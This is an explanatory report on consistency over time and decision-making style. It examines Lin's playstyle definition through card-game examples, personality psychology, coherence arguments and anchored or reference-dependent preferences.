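# Consistency over time as a property of an agent's decision style

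## The question and the terms needed to state it

Consistency over time is a property of agents that choose more than once. In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person, and the theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. Much of it concerns one choice at one moment. When an agent makes a series of choices, they can also fit or fail to fit with one another, and people use the word "consistent" for several quite different kinds of fit. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation in computer science that looks at decisions mainly through video games, Lin (2025) proposed that a certain kind of consistency gives an agent a decision-making style. Some standard vocabulary is needed to identify that kind of consistency and assess the proposal.

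### Two players who win equally often

Suppose two people play the same card game against the same opponents and win equally often over a year, but one is always cautious and the other always aggressive. Anyone who sits with them for a few evenings can tell which is which. Lin points to such pairs at high levels of play, in professional esports and the board game Go, where people recognise individual styles among players with comparable ratings. Both card players seem consistent, but neither makes the same move every time, so it takes some work to say what each of them keeps constant.

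Suppose a card player has 100 chips and one decision left in the hand. If she folds, she keeps her chips. If she raises, she finishes with 160 chips if her cards beat her opponent's and 40 if they do not. Folding and raising are her actions. The state is everything about the situation that her choice may depend on, such as the cards, the chips and the bets so far. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines a policy as a rule that gives an action for each state. *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which the rule gives a probability for each action. Under the looser definition, a player who bluffs at random, raising on one bad hand in five, is still following a policy.

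Neither player can see the opponent's cards, so neither can follow a rule that depends on them. Each has to act on a belief state, the player's own representation of the situation, instead of the true state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the standard treatment, in which a belief state is a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent revises these probabilities after each new observation using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities based on evidence.

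Suppose a player initially thinks her opponent is equally likely to have a weak hand, which she would beat, or a strong hand, which she would lose to. Opponents bet high four times as often with strong hands as with weak ones, so a high bet lowers her chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2. If opponents bet low four times as often with weak hands as with strong ones, a low bet raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. A medium bet is equally common with either hand, so it leaves her chance at 0.5. An exact belief state keeps everything in the history that is needed to make the best possible choice. Computing one is too hard in most realistic problems, and card players use rough guesses instead.

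So far nothing separates the cautious player from the aggressive one, since both can reach the same probabilities from the same bets. They differ in their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worth choosing. A preference in this sense helps to explain a choice. Many economists use the word for the pattern of choices itself. On their usage nobody can choose against a preference, so agreement between preferences and choices is guaranteed and tells us nothing about the agent. This report therefore needs the judgement sense.

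A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how gambles could make the numbers represent strength of preference as well as order. For example, the cautious player might be offered a gamble that pays 160 chips if she wins and 40 if she loses. She considers it exactly as good as 100 chips for certain when her chance of winning is 0.7. On a scale that gives 40 chips a utility of 0 and 160 chips a utility of 1, she therefore assigns 100 chips a utility of 0.7. For the aggressive player, the required chance is 0.4, so the same 100 chips have a utility of 0.4.

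The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Orthodox decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. With a chance *p* of winning, raising has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*. Each player should raise when *p* is higher than the value they put on folding.

| Opponent's bet | Chance of winning | Cautious player (folding worth 0.7) | Aggressive player (folding worth 0.4) |
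|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | Folds | Folds |
| Medium | 0.5 | Folds | Raises |
| Low | 0.8 | Raises | Raises |

The two players act differently only after a medium bet. Raising then leaves a player with 100 chips on average, the same as folding, so their different tastes lead them to play differently but do equally well in the long run. At least in this simple game, each player applies the same utilities in every hand, and their moves vary because their beliefs do.

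Most real hands involve more than one decision. A player facing a medium bet, for example, might also be able to pay a few chips to see another card before choosing whether to fold or raise. A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem. This one starts with a choice among three branches (fold, raise, pay). The "pay" branch leads to a fork, where the card either helps or does not, and each side of the fork ends in another choice between folding and raising. A plan is a choice, made in advance, of what to do at every point of the tree that the player may reach. There are six plans here: folding at once, raising at once, and four that begin by paying, such as "pay, then raise if the card helps and fold if it does not". A plan can be written in the same form as part of a policy, but a policy describes what the player does in each state as she reaches it, whereas she adopts a plan at the start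 and may not carry it out.

### Three meanings of "consistent over time"

An agent has state-by-state consistency if, in every state it reaches, it takes an action that its one unchanging preference function ranks highest there. This is one thing people may mean when they call an agent consistent. Both card players have it, provided that their values of 0.7 and 0.4 stay the same from the first hand to the last. So does a commuter who weighs money against comfort in the same way every morning. She takes the bus on dry days and a taxi in heavy rain, but her choices vary only because the weather does. She would lose this consistency if, on two equally wet mornings with the same fares, comfort mattered greatly to her on Monday and not at all on Tuesday.

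Consistency can also mean that the agent carries out the plan it judged best. The technical version is dynamic consistency, which economists call time consistency, and it requires that the agent still judge the plan best at each later point the plan leads to. Suppose the aggressive player pays for the extra card, planning to fold if it does not help. It does not help, and he raises anyway. He may win the hand, but he has dropped his plan. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday case, a woman who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever the time to do it comes close, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. People seem to differ in this respect. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) reports experiments in which subjects chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and at least half of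 them were time consistent.

Or the speaker may mean that the agent's choices, taken together, do not defeat its own ends. An agent can fail at this even when every step looks sensible. Andreou takes an example from the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in which someone with an important memo to write takes a break to surf the web. One more second of surfing will not stop her from finishing the memo, and she would enjoy it. The same is true of each second after that, until there is no time left to write anything. Her preferences have not changed. At every moment she prefers one more second of surfing to stopping, and at every moment she would much rather finish the memo than surf all day. Taken at face value, those preferences form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because each extra second would need a higher value than the one before, yet the last would need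 a lower value than the first. She need not have broken a plan, either, since she may never have decided when to stop. A more famous example of the same problem in decision theory is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

An agent can be consistent in one of these ways without being consistent in the others. The most familiar example is a man who resolves every evening to start work the next day and puts it off every morning. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, called this the "mañana effect".

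For example, suppose the work will cause the man 10 units of discomfort if he does it tomorrow, and each day's delay adds 2 units because the job grows. He counts discomfort today in full and discomfort on any later day at half. In the evening, starting tomorrow counts as 5 and starting the day after counts as 6 (half of 12), so he sincerely resolves to start tomorrow. In the morning, starting that day counts as the full 10, while waiting one more day still counts as 6, so he waits. The next evening he reasons the same way and makes the same resolution.

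This man always applies the same rule for weighing near discomfort against distant discomfort, so he has state-by-state consistency, but he lacks dynamic consistency. Whether he also defeats his own ends depends on what he does next. If he starts on Thursday instead of Tuesday and still meets the deadline, he has broken two resolutions but lost little. If he never starts, he is in the same position as the woman with the memo.

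The man passes the test of judging by the same preferences only if we describe those preferences by distance from the present, as "today" and "tomorrow". Economists call preferences time invariant when they stay the same under that description. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* explains that someone with such preferences who now prefers X in *n* units of time to Y in *m* units will still prefer X in *n* units to Y in *m* units after some time has passed. If we describe the man's preferences by calendar date, however, they flip overnight. On Monday evening he would rather work on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but on Tuesday morning he would rather work on Wednesday. Strotz wrote that the man who throws out yesterday's plan has not had an unexpected change of taste or learned anything new about the future. Yet Strotz also called him a different person today, with a new discount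 function (the schedule of weights he gives to nearer and later times) that is just the old one shifted forward.

### What Lin's claim turns on

Lin claims that an agent's preferences shape its decisions, and that different preferences lead to different outcomes in the same environment. When the preferences stay consistent, so that the agent's chosen action agrees with its own evaluation in every state it encounters, this consistency is a decision-making style.

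The wording suggests that the agent judges by the same preferences in each state. But Lin also uses "temporal consistency" to name a working assumption that the agent would still endorse each decision if it could re-evaluate the same situation with what it knows now. This second condition concerns how the agent looks back on its choices, and an agent might meet either condition without the other.

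Who counts as having a style depends on which meaning we choose. If a style requires only the same preferences in every state, the man who puts off his work has one as definite as the cautious card player's, and saying that someone has a style is not praise. If it requires carrying out the plans one judged best, he has none, and judging by Halevy's result, a sizeable minority of people might also lack one, at least in decisions about money and waiting. If it requires choices that do not defeat the agent's own ends, having a style is an achievement. Arguments that inconsistent agents harm themselves would then also be arguments for having a style, which they would not be on the weaker reading.

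An observer would also need different evidence in each case. Choices alone might reveal a constant preference, given enough of them in enough different states. To establish that someone has dropped a plan, the observer must know what the plan was, and to establish self-defeat, the observer needs some independent evidence of what the agent wanted in the first place.

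## A decision style as one preference function applied in every state

Lin begins with the point that a style can exist only in situations where more than one option is viable. If every problem had a single best solution, agents would differ only in whether they found it. Lin's example is unrestricted Gomoku, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row. The player with the black stones can always win with perfect play, so once people know the winning strategy, they can only repeat it. Chess and Go may have perfect solutions too, but nobody can compute them, which leaves room for players to differ.

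"Viable" has to mean viable by some standard other than the agent's own preferences, which usually leave it just one best option. In the card game, the standard could be average winnings. Folding and raising are then equally good after a medium bet, the only bet to which the cautious and aggressive players respond differently. After a high bet, folding leaves a player with 100 chips but raising leaves only 64 on average, so raising is hardly viable.

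Lin also requires that something in the environment respond to the agent's decisions, and that the agent not fully control it. An opponent is one example. Without this condition, an image generator that picks the colour of one pixel after another would count as having a playstyle. Lin excludes features of a game that don't affect anyone's choices. Music and graphics may change how a game feels, but they are not part of the playstyle if the player would make the same moves without them.

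### The symbols and the rule

Lin describes each decision problem both as it is and as the agent sees it. The environment consists of five items, (S, A, T, Ω, O), and the agent consists of four, (B, τ, PF, I).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the card game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible true states of the world | Both players' cards, the chips and the bets |
| A | The available actions | Fold, raise, pay for another card |
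| T(s′ \| s, a) | The probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s | The chance that the next card is an ace |
| Ω | The observations the agent can receive | Her own cards and the bets she sees |
| O(o \| s′) | The probability of observation o in state s′ | The chance of a high bet from an opponent with a strong hand |
| B | The agent's possible belief states | "I have 100 chips and a 0.5 chance of winning" |
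| τ(b′ \| b, a) | The agent's own estimate of how likely belief state b′ is after action a in belief state b | How likely she thinks it is that another card will help |
| PF(b′, b) | The anchored preference function, which scores b′ from the standpoint of b | How good 160 chips looks to someone in her position |
| I(o) | The agent's way of turning an observation into a belief state | What she concludes from a medium bet |

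The first five items come from a standard model of decisions under incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process. That model normally also includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Lin's list for the environment has no reward. The agent's own preference function replaces it, so the environment doesn't determine what a player should want.

Lin also lets each agent form beliefs in its own way. The function I need not follow Bayes' rule, and two players who see the same bet may draw different conclusions from it. As Lin writes it, the function takes a single observation, so a player who needs to remember the last ten hands fits the model only if we count her record of those hands as part of what she observes.

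The decision rule is:

a* = argmax PF(τ(b, a), b), taken over all actions a in A

For each action, the agent predicts the belief state it would be in next and scores that belief state given its current state. It then takes the action with the highest score, which is the "argmax". State-by-state consistency, which Lin calls "playstyle consistency", means that the agent uses the same preference function, PF, in every state it reaches.

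An action can often lead to more than one belief state. For these cases Lin gives an expected-value version:

π(b, o) = argmax E[PF(b′, b)], with b′ drawn from τ(b′ | b, a)

Here π is the agent's policy and E is the expected value, worked out with the agent's own probabilities.

Suppose each player has 100 chips and faces a medium bet, with a 0.5 chance of winning. They can fold, raise, or pay 20 chips for another card, which is equally likely to help or not. If the card helps, the chance of winning rises to 0.8; otherwise it drops to 0.2. The cautious player scores these two positions at 0.68 and 0.52, and the aggressive player at 0.60 and 0.25. Folding is worth 0.7 to the cautious player and 0.4 to the aggressive player, as before.

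| Action | Possible results | Cautious player | Aggressive player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 100 chips for certain | **0.7** | 0.4 |
| Raise | 160 or 40 chips | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = **0.5** |
| Pay | 80 chips left and a good or bad position | 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425 |

She folds and he raises. Each of them has followed the rule.

The option of paying shows why the two versions of the rule can give different answers. The card is useful because the player can raise if it helps and fold if it does not. To account for this, she has to score each position separately and then average the scores, as the expected-value version does. Before she sees the card, her average forecast of her chance of winning is still 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2. If τ(b, a) stood for that average, paying would seem to waste 20 chips.

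Lin also writes a version for the real environment, averaging over T and O instead of τ. This version matters when the agent is wrong about the world. Suppose opponents who make medium bets are bluffing much more often than the cautious player thinks. Someone with her preferences and better information would raise. She folds because she is wrong about her opponents, but folding is still the best action by her own forecast, so she has not been inconsistent.

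### Why the scores start from the current belief state

Lin anchors the scores because of a voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. When a group votes on candidates two at a time, a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

The same thing can happen to a single agent with several criteria. Suppose a player is choosing among three positions, and prefers one position to another if it is better on at least two of three counts:

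- On safety, she ranks them X, Y, Z.
- On speed, she ranks them Y, Z, X.
- On surprise, she ranks them Z, X, Y.

X beats Y on safety and surprise, Y beats Z on safety and speed, and Z beats X on speed and surprise. No position is best, so a rule of picking the best one doesn't help her choose.

As with the woman and her memo, numerical scores cannot represent a circle like this. If she scores every position from her current belief state and has finitely many actions, at least one action will have the top score.

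However, the use of numbers removes the circle, which anchoring alone would not do. The player with three criteria makes all her comparisons from the same belief state and still finds no best option. Lin excludes her by assuming that an agent has a score for each option. The anchor lets those scores change when the agent's situation changes. Lin expressly does not require a global or transitive ordering of belief states. (An ordering is transitive if preferring X to Y and Y to Z always means preferring X to Z.) Comparisons only have to be well defined from each anchor. An agent can therefore use a single function and still prefer Y to Z from one belief state and Z to Y from another, because the agent's current belief state is one of the function's inputs.

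In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) cite experimental evidence that people's choices depend on a reference level, often the status quo, and that people often reverse their preferences when it changes. They explain this by saying that losses and disadvantages affect people more than gains and advantages. For example, someone might prefer whichever of two prizes she already has, because giving it up would bother her more than getting the other one would please her.

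Tversky and Kahneman's theory is more specific than Lin's because it includes a claim about how the starting point matters. Lin's function can vary with the starting point in any way, so it is much harder for an agent to violate the definition.

### Consistency as later approval

An agent can follow the anchored rule and still fail Lin's other condition, that it would still endorse its past decisions given what it knows now. Suppose the aggressive player raises after a medium bet because he scores raising highest. He later learns that this opponent makes medium bets only with strong hands. He no longer endorses the raise and thinks he should have folded, but his preferences have not changed and he followed the rule at the time.

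Conversely, the cautious player might break her rule by accident and raise against her own scores. If she then discovers that her opponent makes medium bets only with weak hands, she will endorse the raise.

The difference also affects how much an agent can change without losing its style. On the endorsement account, Lin allows an agent's beliefs and preferences to evolve, and counts the playstyle as the same if the agent still approves of its past decisions. If a style is one unchanging preference function, an agent whose function changes has a new style, whether or not it approves of its past decisions.

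### Style, policy, goal, skill and person

Lin argues that a style is different from a policy, even though a policy covers everything the agent would do. In a life-threatening moment in an adventure game, players with different intentions may all make the same move because it is the only way to survive. Similarly, if every opponent bet high, the two card players would both fold every hand. They would have the same policy in practice, but their preferences would still differ.

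Lin also points out that two AI agents can learn different policies from the same reward by the same method, because they started from different random settings or had different experiences. This is consistent with the anchored rule, since the reward is the trainer's and the preferences an agent ends up with may not match it.

Lin also makes the stronger claim that policies can differ even between agents with the same beliefs and utilities. This is harder to reconcile with the rule, because two agents with the same forecasts and scores can choose differently only when several actions tie for the top score or when one of the agents fails to take its best action. In Lin's example, two agents have identical estimates of each action's value, but one always takes the best action and the other chooses partly at random. If the estimates stand for preferences, the second agent sometimes breaks the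 rule.

Because preferences and policies are only loosely connected, Lin concludes that a playstyle exists insofar as there are observable, structured and consistent differences between agents under comparable conditions. Taken literally, this conflicts with the formal definition, because the card players who only ever face high bets would not differ in style even though their preference functions differ. It seems better to treat the preference function as the style and observable differences as evidence of it.

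Goals are easier to separate from style. For Lin, a goal concerns what the agent intends and the final outcome, while a style also includes how the agent gets there. The card players, for example, share the goal of winning chips. A preference function can distinguish two routes to the same result because it scores each belief state along the way. Lin also separates goals from rewards. An agent's goals arise from its beliefs, while a reward is a designer's attempt to express a goal as a single number, which may leave out much of what the designer cared about.

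*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) offers some direct evidence about skill. It describes a game-playing agent that can fight in any of 17 styles on request, tested against 19 types of enemy in three locations. The agent won all its battles when no style was requested. When told to rely on traps, it won 92% and scored 0.98 out of 1 for keeping to that style. When told to fight at close quarters, it won 83% and scored 0.90. So one agent can play well in very different ways, although this one won less often when asked for these styles.

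It is less clear whether that agent has 17 styles in Lin's sense. We could say that it has a different preference function for each request, or that it has one function, which favours doing whatever the latest request specifies, and that the request is part of its situation.

Lin allows one person to have several styles and switch between them, several people to share a style, and styles to blend. Lin requires that whoever is switching or blending knows it, so that the change is intentional. A card player who decides to play aggressively tonight has switched styles in this sense, but one who gets reckless when she is tired and does not notice has not.

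It can be hard to tell a change of style from a change of circumstances. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the same game-playing agent can behave quite differently from one game to another and at different stages of a single game. One agent played close to what game theory recommends early on and mostly aggressively later. Its preferences may have changed, or they may have stayed the same while the later stages gave it better reasons to attack. The label "aggressive" describes the agent's behavior, which is consistent with either explanation.

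### Two notions from psychology

Personality psychologists faced the same problem long before Lin. For most of the twentieth century, they looked for people who were, say, more aggressive or more conscientious than others in every kind of situation, but the correlations they found in behaviour between situations were typically low. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that researchers had been treating an important part of personality as noise. A person might reliably do one thing in one situation and something else in another, and this pattern could be as characteristic of her as her average behaviour.

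Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then compared each child with the camp average for each situation. This comparison matters because most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, and we can learn little about any one child from a pattern that nearly all of them share.

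One child's verbal aggression was unusually high when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer was friendly. A different child's verbal aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when a peer was friendly. To test whether these profiles were stable, the researchers split each child's encounters into two samples and correlated the two resulting profiles. If the variation were only noise, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. These are averages over very different children, and some are weak, but all four were statistically significant.

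Mischel and Shoda also looked again at a study that measured how conscientious 63 college students were in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their profiles were much more stable. The average correlation was near 0.5 for these students and trivial for those who thought of themselves as inconsistent. When people call themselves consistent, they may be noticing this stable pattern.

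This is close to Lin's idea that behaviour can vary while something underneath it stays the same. Mischel and Shoda's theory includes how a person interprets a situation, what she expects to happen, and her goals, values and feelings. These correspond roughly to Lin's I, τ and PF.

However, Mischel and Shoda deny that people's decisions simply reflect calculations of expected utility. Someone who is already feeling low may react to criticism with a despair far out of proportion to it. Lin could accommodate this by including the person's mood in her belief state, but the rule would still require her to choose the action with the best score. A stable profile does not show that she does this, since the camp children might have acted from habit, without comparing any options.

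Other psychologists define decision-making style as a habit. Scott and Bruce, in *Decision-Making Style* (1995), used four samples of people to develop a questionnaire on the subject. *Personality traits, emotional intelligence and decision-making styles in Lebanese universities medical students* quotes their definition, in which a style is a "learned habitual response pattern" and "not a personality trait". They set out to measure four styles and found a fifth along the way. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* describes all five:

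- Rational: searching thoroughly and weighing the alternatives logically.
- Intuitive: relying on hunches and feelings.
- Dependent: looking for advice and direction from others.
- Avoidant: postponing decisions or avoiding them.
- Spontaneous: getting the decision over with as quickly as possible.

According to *Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening*, a person can use more than one of these styles and may prefer one of them in a particular context. The styles are also related to personality, though they are not traits themselves. Studies reviewed in *The Role of Personality Traits and Decision-Making Styles in Career Decision-Making Difficulties* link conscientiousness to the rational style and neuroticism to the avoidant one, but they disagree about whether extraverts use the rational style more or less than other people.

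Scott and Bruce's styles mostly describe how people reach a decision, while Lin's preference function describes which results they prefer. Two equally cautious card players could have the same preference function even if one calculates the odds and the other goes by feel. Lin's model would include this difference only if it affected their actions, for example if one took an extra minute to think and the rules treated this as an action.

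The two notions also differ in how closely they tie style to success. Lin is especially interested in players who do equally well in different ways, whereas some styles on Scott and Bruce's questionnaire are associated with worse results. UBC Sauder lists correlations from a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, in which people with a more rational style tended to report better outcomes from their decisions (a correlation of 0.21), while those with a more avoidant or spontaneous style tended to report worse ones (−0.29 and −0.33). These correlations are modest and do not show that the styles caused the outcomes. A person could score high on the avoidant scale and suffer for it, yet still have a definite style in Lin's sense, provided that her own preferences rank putting decisions off highest each time.

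## What the definition rules out and what it allows

Suppose a third card player shows no pattern. In each of five hands he has 100 chips, holds the same cards and faces a medium bet. He raises in the first two hands, folds in the next two and raises in the last. A useful definition of consistency over time should exclude him, or at least distinguish him from the cautious player. Whether Lin's definition does so depends on what we allow into a belief state and the preference function.

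### A function that fits any policy

The simplest case is one in which each action leads to a single, known belief state. Take any policy, however strange, and define the anchored preference function like this:

PF(b′, b) = 1 if b′ is where the policy leads from b, and 0 otherwise

In every belief state, the policy's own action scores 1 and no other action scores higher, so the agent has state-by-state consistency. The construction works for every policy, so the definition excludes none in this setting.

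For example, suppose a woman can live in town A, B or C and may move once a year. She always moves from A to B and from B back to A, and if she ever lived in C she would stay there. She meets the definition because we can give a score of 1 to moving from A to B, moving from B to A and staying in C, and a score of 0 to every other choice.

The erratic card player is a harder case because he seems to do different things in the same belief state. If we count the hand number as part of his situation, though, he has five belief states instead of one, and a single function can favour raising in the first, second and fifth hands and folding in the other two. (Raising can leave him with either 160 chips or 40, so the function has to give 1 to both results in the hands where he raises.) If belief states contain the agent's whole history, none ever occurs twice, so every possible sequence of actions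 fits some function. Lin sets no limit on how much history a belief state can contain, and lists memory of long histories among the internal factors that shape how agents behave.

The commuter who cares about comfort on Monday but not on an equally wet Tuesday satisfies the definition in the same way if we count the day of the week as part of her situation.

An agent can satisfy the definition even more easily by being indifferent between all its options. An agent that scores two actions equally may take either, so a function that gives 0 to everything permits any behaviour. The definition is therefore informative only about agents that strictly prefer some options to others.

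Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used almost the same construction in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will sometimes accept an avoidable loss, and it does better to maximise expected utility. Some people inferred from this that highly intelligent systems will pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection with the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else. Any other behaviour also maximises some utility function, so maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals.

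Lin's definition is even easier to satisfy than the one Shah criticised, because it gets the same result without any history. If the woman who moves back and forth between A and B had a single utility for each town, she would have to value both B above A and A above B. An anchored function lets her score B higher when she is in A and A higher when she is in B, with no memory of the past or special interest in it.

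### Replies to Shah

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between goals and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Two longer replies are more useful for judging Lin's definition because each suggests a way to give it content.

One is to restrict what the agent's values can be about. The blog post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some final time, in a setting with no uncertainty. Suppose the woman cares only about where she lives at the end of the last year, and that every town is always open to her. Her policy is to stay wherever she is. She stays in A when she could move to B, so A must be at least as good as B. She also stays in B when she could move to A, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies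 to C. Her policy is therefore optimal only if all three towns are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too. More generally, by the theorem, only equal values fit a policy exactly when its choices conflict in this way across all the final states, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

So some behaviour does fail if we decide in advance what the agent may care about. However, this result depends on there being no rewards along the way. According to the post, if we can freely choose the rewards at earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial set of them. Lin's function scores every step, so it is permissive in the same way. Under Lin's definition, the woman who always stays put can strictly prefer whichever town she already lives in, and this doesn't seem an odd thing to want.

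Grace replies that coherence arguments constrain combinations of behaviour with preferences and beliefs, not behaviour alone. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Suppose the program wants only three things, that the user has a membership, that the membership is a good one and that the user has money, but weights them differently in different comparisons. Then it is incoherent, even though an outside observer could make its behaviour look coherent by supposing that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

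Applied to Lin's definition, this means that the function must be the one the agent actually uses, not just one that fits what it does. This matches Lin's description of preferences as hidden within the agent's internal mechanisms. The erratic player then doesn't meet the definition if what he weighs really changes from one hand to the next.

But this helps only partly, because Grace accepts that a creature could coherently value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The commuter could be similar. She may have one function that takes the day as an input, because the day matters to her in itself, or she may have had two, because she cared about comfort on Monday and then stopped. She makes the same trips in either case, and it may be hard to say what difference in her mind would determine which is true.

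Grace also argues that coherence can matter without making any behaviour impossible, because it can make some behaviour less likely. This seems true of styles as well. Very few people want to raise on exactly the first, second and fifth hands. If we learn that a player has one fixed set of preferences, we should expect a more regular pattern, though we can't rule this one out.

### What remains under uncertainty

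The expected-value version of Lin's rule does exclude something. Suppose a man has a spare concert ticket and two friends, Ann and Ben. He can give it to Ann, which leads to belief state b₁, or give it to Ben, which leads to b₂. Or he can toss a fair coin, which leads to b₁ or b₂ with equal chance. The score for tossing the coin is:

½ × PF(b₁, b) + ½ × PF(b₂, b)

The toss's score is the average of the other two, so it is never higher than the larger one. If giving Ann the ticket scores 0.7 and giving it to Ben scores 0.4, the toss scores 0.55, and he should give it to Ann. If both score 0.6, the toss also scores 0.6, so he may toss the coin but can't prefer that to giving the ticket to either of them directly.

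The same is true for any odds and any number of results, so the rule excludes every strict preference for randomising. A card player who raises on one in five of her bad hands follows the rule only if raising and folding score equally for her on bad hands.

This is a real restriction, and it may not be a welcome one. Many people would rather toss the coin than pick a friend because they think it's fairer, and they don't seem confused. Lin's framework can allow this preference in two ways.

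One option is to use the simpler version of the rule, which scores the single belief state that the agent expects. Tossing the coin then leads to a third belief state, in which Ann and Ben have equal chances, and the function can give this state any score. If that score is 0.9, the man strictly prefers to toss. The two versions of Lin's rule therefore differ in which preferences they allow, as well as in how they value information.

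The other option is to describe the results in more detail. "Ann has the ticket because she won a fair toss" is a different belief state from "Ann has the ticket because I picked her", and the man can score it higher. This makes his preference fit the definition. But if belief states always record the agent's last action, no two actions can lead to the same belief state. We can then give 1 to every possible result of the policy's action and 0 to all other results, and the function fits any policy under uncertainty, just as it did without uncertainty.

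### Preferences that run in a circle

Because Lin doesn't require a global or transitive ordering, the definition doesn't connect the scores from one belief state with those from another. An agent in state A may prefer B to everything else, prefer C once it is in B, and prefer A once it is in C. The agent then cycles through the three states forever, even though each step is consistent and the function never changes.

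Someone might behave like this without being very peculiar. Munro and Sugden (2001) point out in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* that Tversky and Kahneman's theory of loss aversion permits such circles if people take whatever they now own as their reference point. We can build an example using a simple form of the theory, in which a person scores the gain or loss of each good separately and adds up the results.

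Suppose a shopper gives these scores to changes in how much she has of any kind of fruit:

- Gaining one piece scores 1, and gaining two scores 1.7.
- Losing one piece scores −1.2, and losing two scores −1.8.

An agent trading fruit weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, which is loss aversion, and weighs the second piece of the same fruit gained or lost less than the first. She starts with two apples and a pear and is offered a pear and a plum for both apples. The pear and the plum score 1 each and losing the apples scores −1.8, for a total of 0.2. Doing nothing scores 0, so she accepts and has two pears and a plum. She then swaps both pears for an apple and a plum, and then both plums for an apple and a pear. Each swap also scores 0.2, but together the three trades return her to two apples and a pear, and anyone trading with her could have charged a small fee at every step.

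She wouldn't have preferred to go round in the opposite direction. Trading her first basket for the one with an apple and two plums would have lost her an apple and the pear and gained her two plums, for a score of −1.2 − 1.2 + 1.7 = −0.7.

The circle depends on the second lost piece hurting less than the first. If each lost piece lowered her score by 1.2, losing two would lower it by 2.4, the first trade would score −0.4, and she would keep her apples. Munro and Sugden trace the circles to this part of the theory, which they argue does nothing to explain the evidence on how reference points affect consumer choices. Their own theory rules circles out by assumption and still allows people to favour what they already have.

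Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, examines a condition that stops the circle in a different way. It rules out choosing one prospect over another, taking the chosen one as the new reference point, and then preferring the rejected one. The shopper breaks this condition on her first trade. When her original basket is her reference point, she prefers the basket with two pears to the basket with two plums, but once she has the two pears, she prefers the two plums. If she met Sagi's condition and could always choose among all three baskets, she would trade at most once. Sagi shows that a surprising number of models violate the condition, including cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people choose between gambles.

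### When the scores come from a single utility function

One simple condition guarantees that circles cannot occur. For all belief states a, b and c, suppose that:

PF(c, a) = PF(c, b) + PF(b, a)

Going from a to c is worth the same whether the agent goes directly or stops at b on the way. Differences in height work the same way. If a village is 200 metres above the valley and a hut is 300 metres above the village, the hut is 500 metres above the valley.

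We can recover the "heights" from the scores. Pick any belief state r as a baseline, and define the utility of each belief state x as u(x) = PF(x, r). Applying the condition to a move from r to b′ with a stop at b gives PF(b′, r) = PF(b′, b) + PF(b, r). Rearranging this, we get:

PF(b′, b) = u(b′) − u(b)

The scores therefore come from a single utility function. A different baseline would add the same constant to every utility and leave the differences between them unchanged.

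Under this definition, the scores around any cycle must add up to zero. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives a total of [u(B) − u(A)] + [u(C) − u(B)] + [u(A) − u(C)], which cancels to zero. The three steps therefore can't all be improvements.

The table shows two residents of the three towns. The one with utilities of 0 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C meets the condition, and the other fails it.

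| Resident | Lives in | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | A | 0 | 2 | **5** | Moves to C |
| Passes | B | −2 | 0 | **3** | Moves to C |
| Passes | C | −5 | −3 | **0** | Stays |
| Fails | A | 0 | **2** | −1 | Moves to B |
| Fails | B | −2 | 0 | **3** | Moves to C |
| Fails | C | **1** | −3 | 0 | Moves to A |

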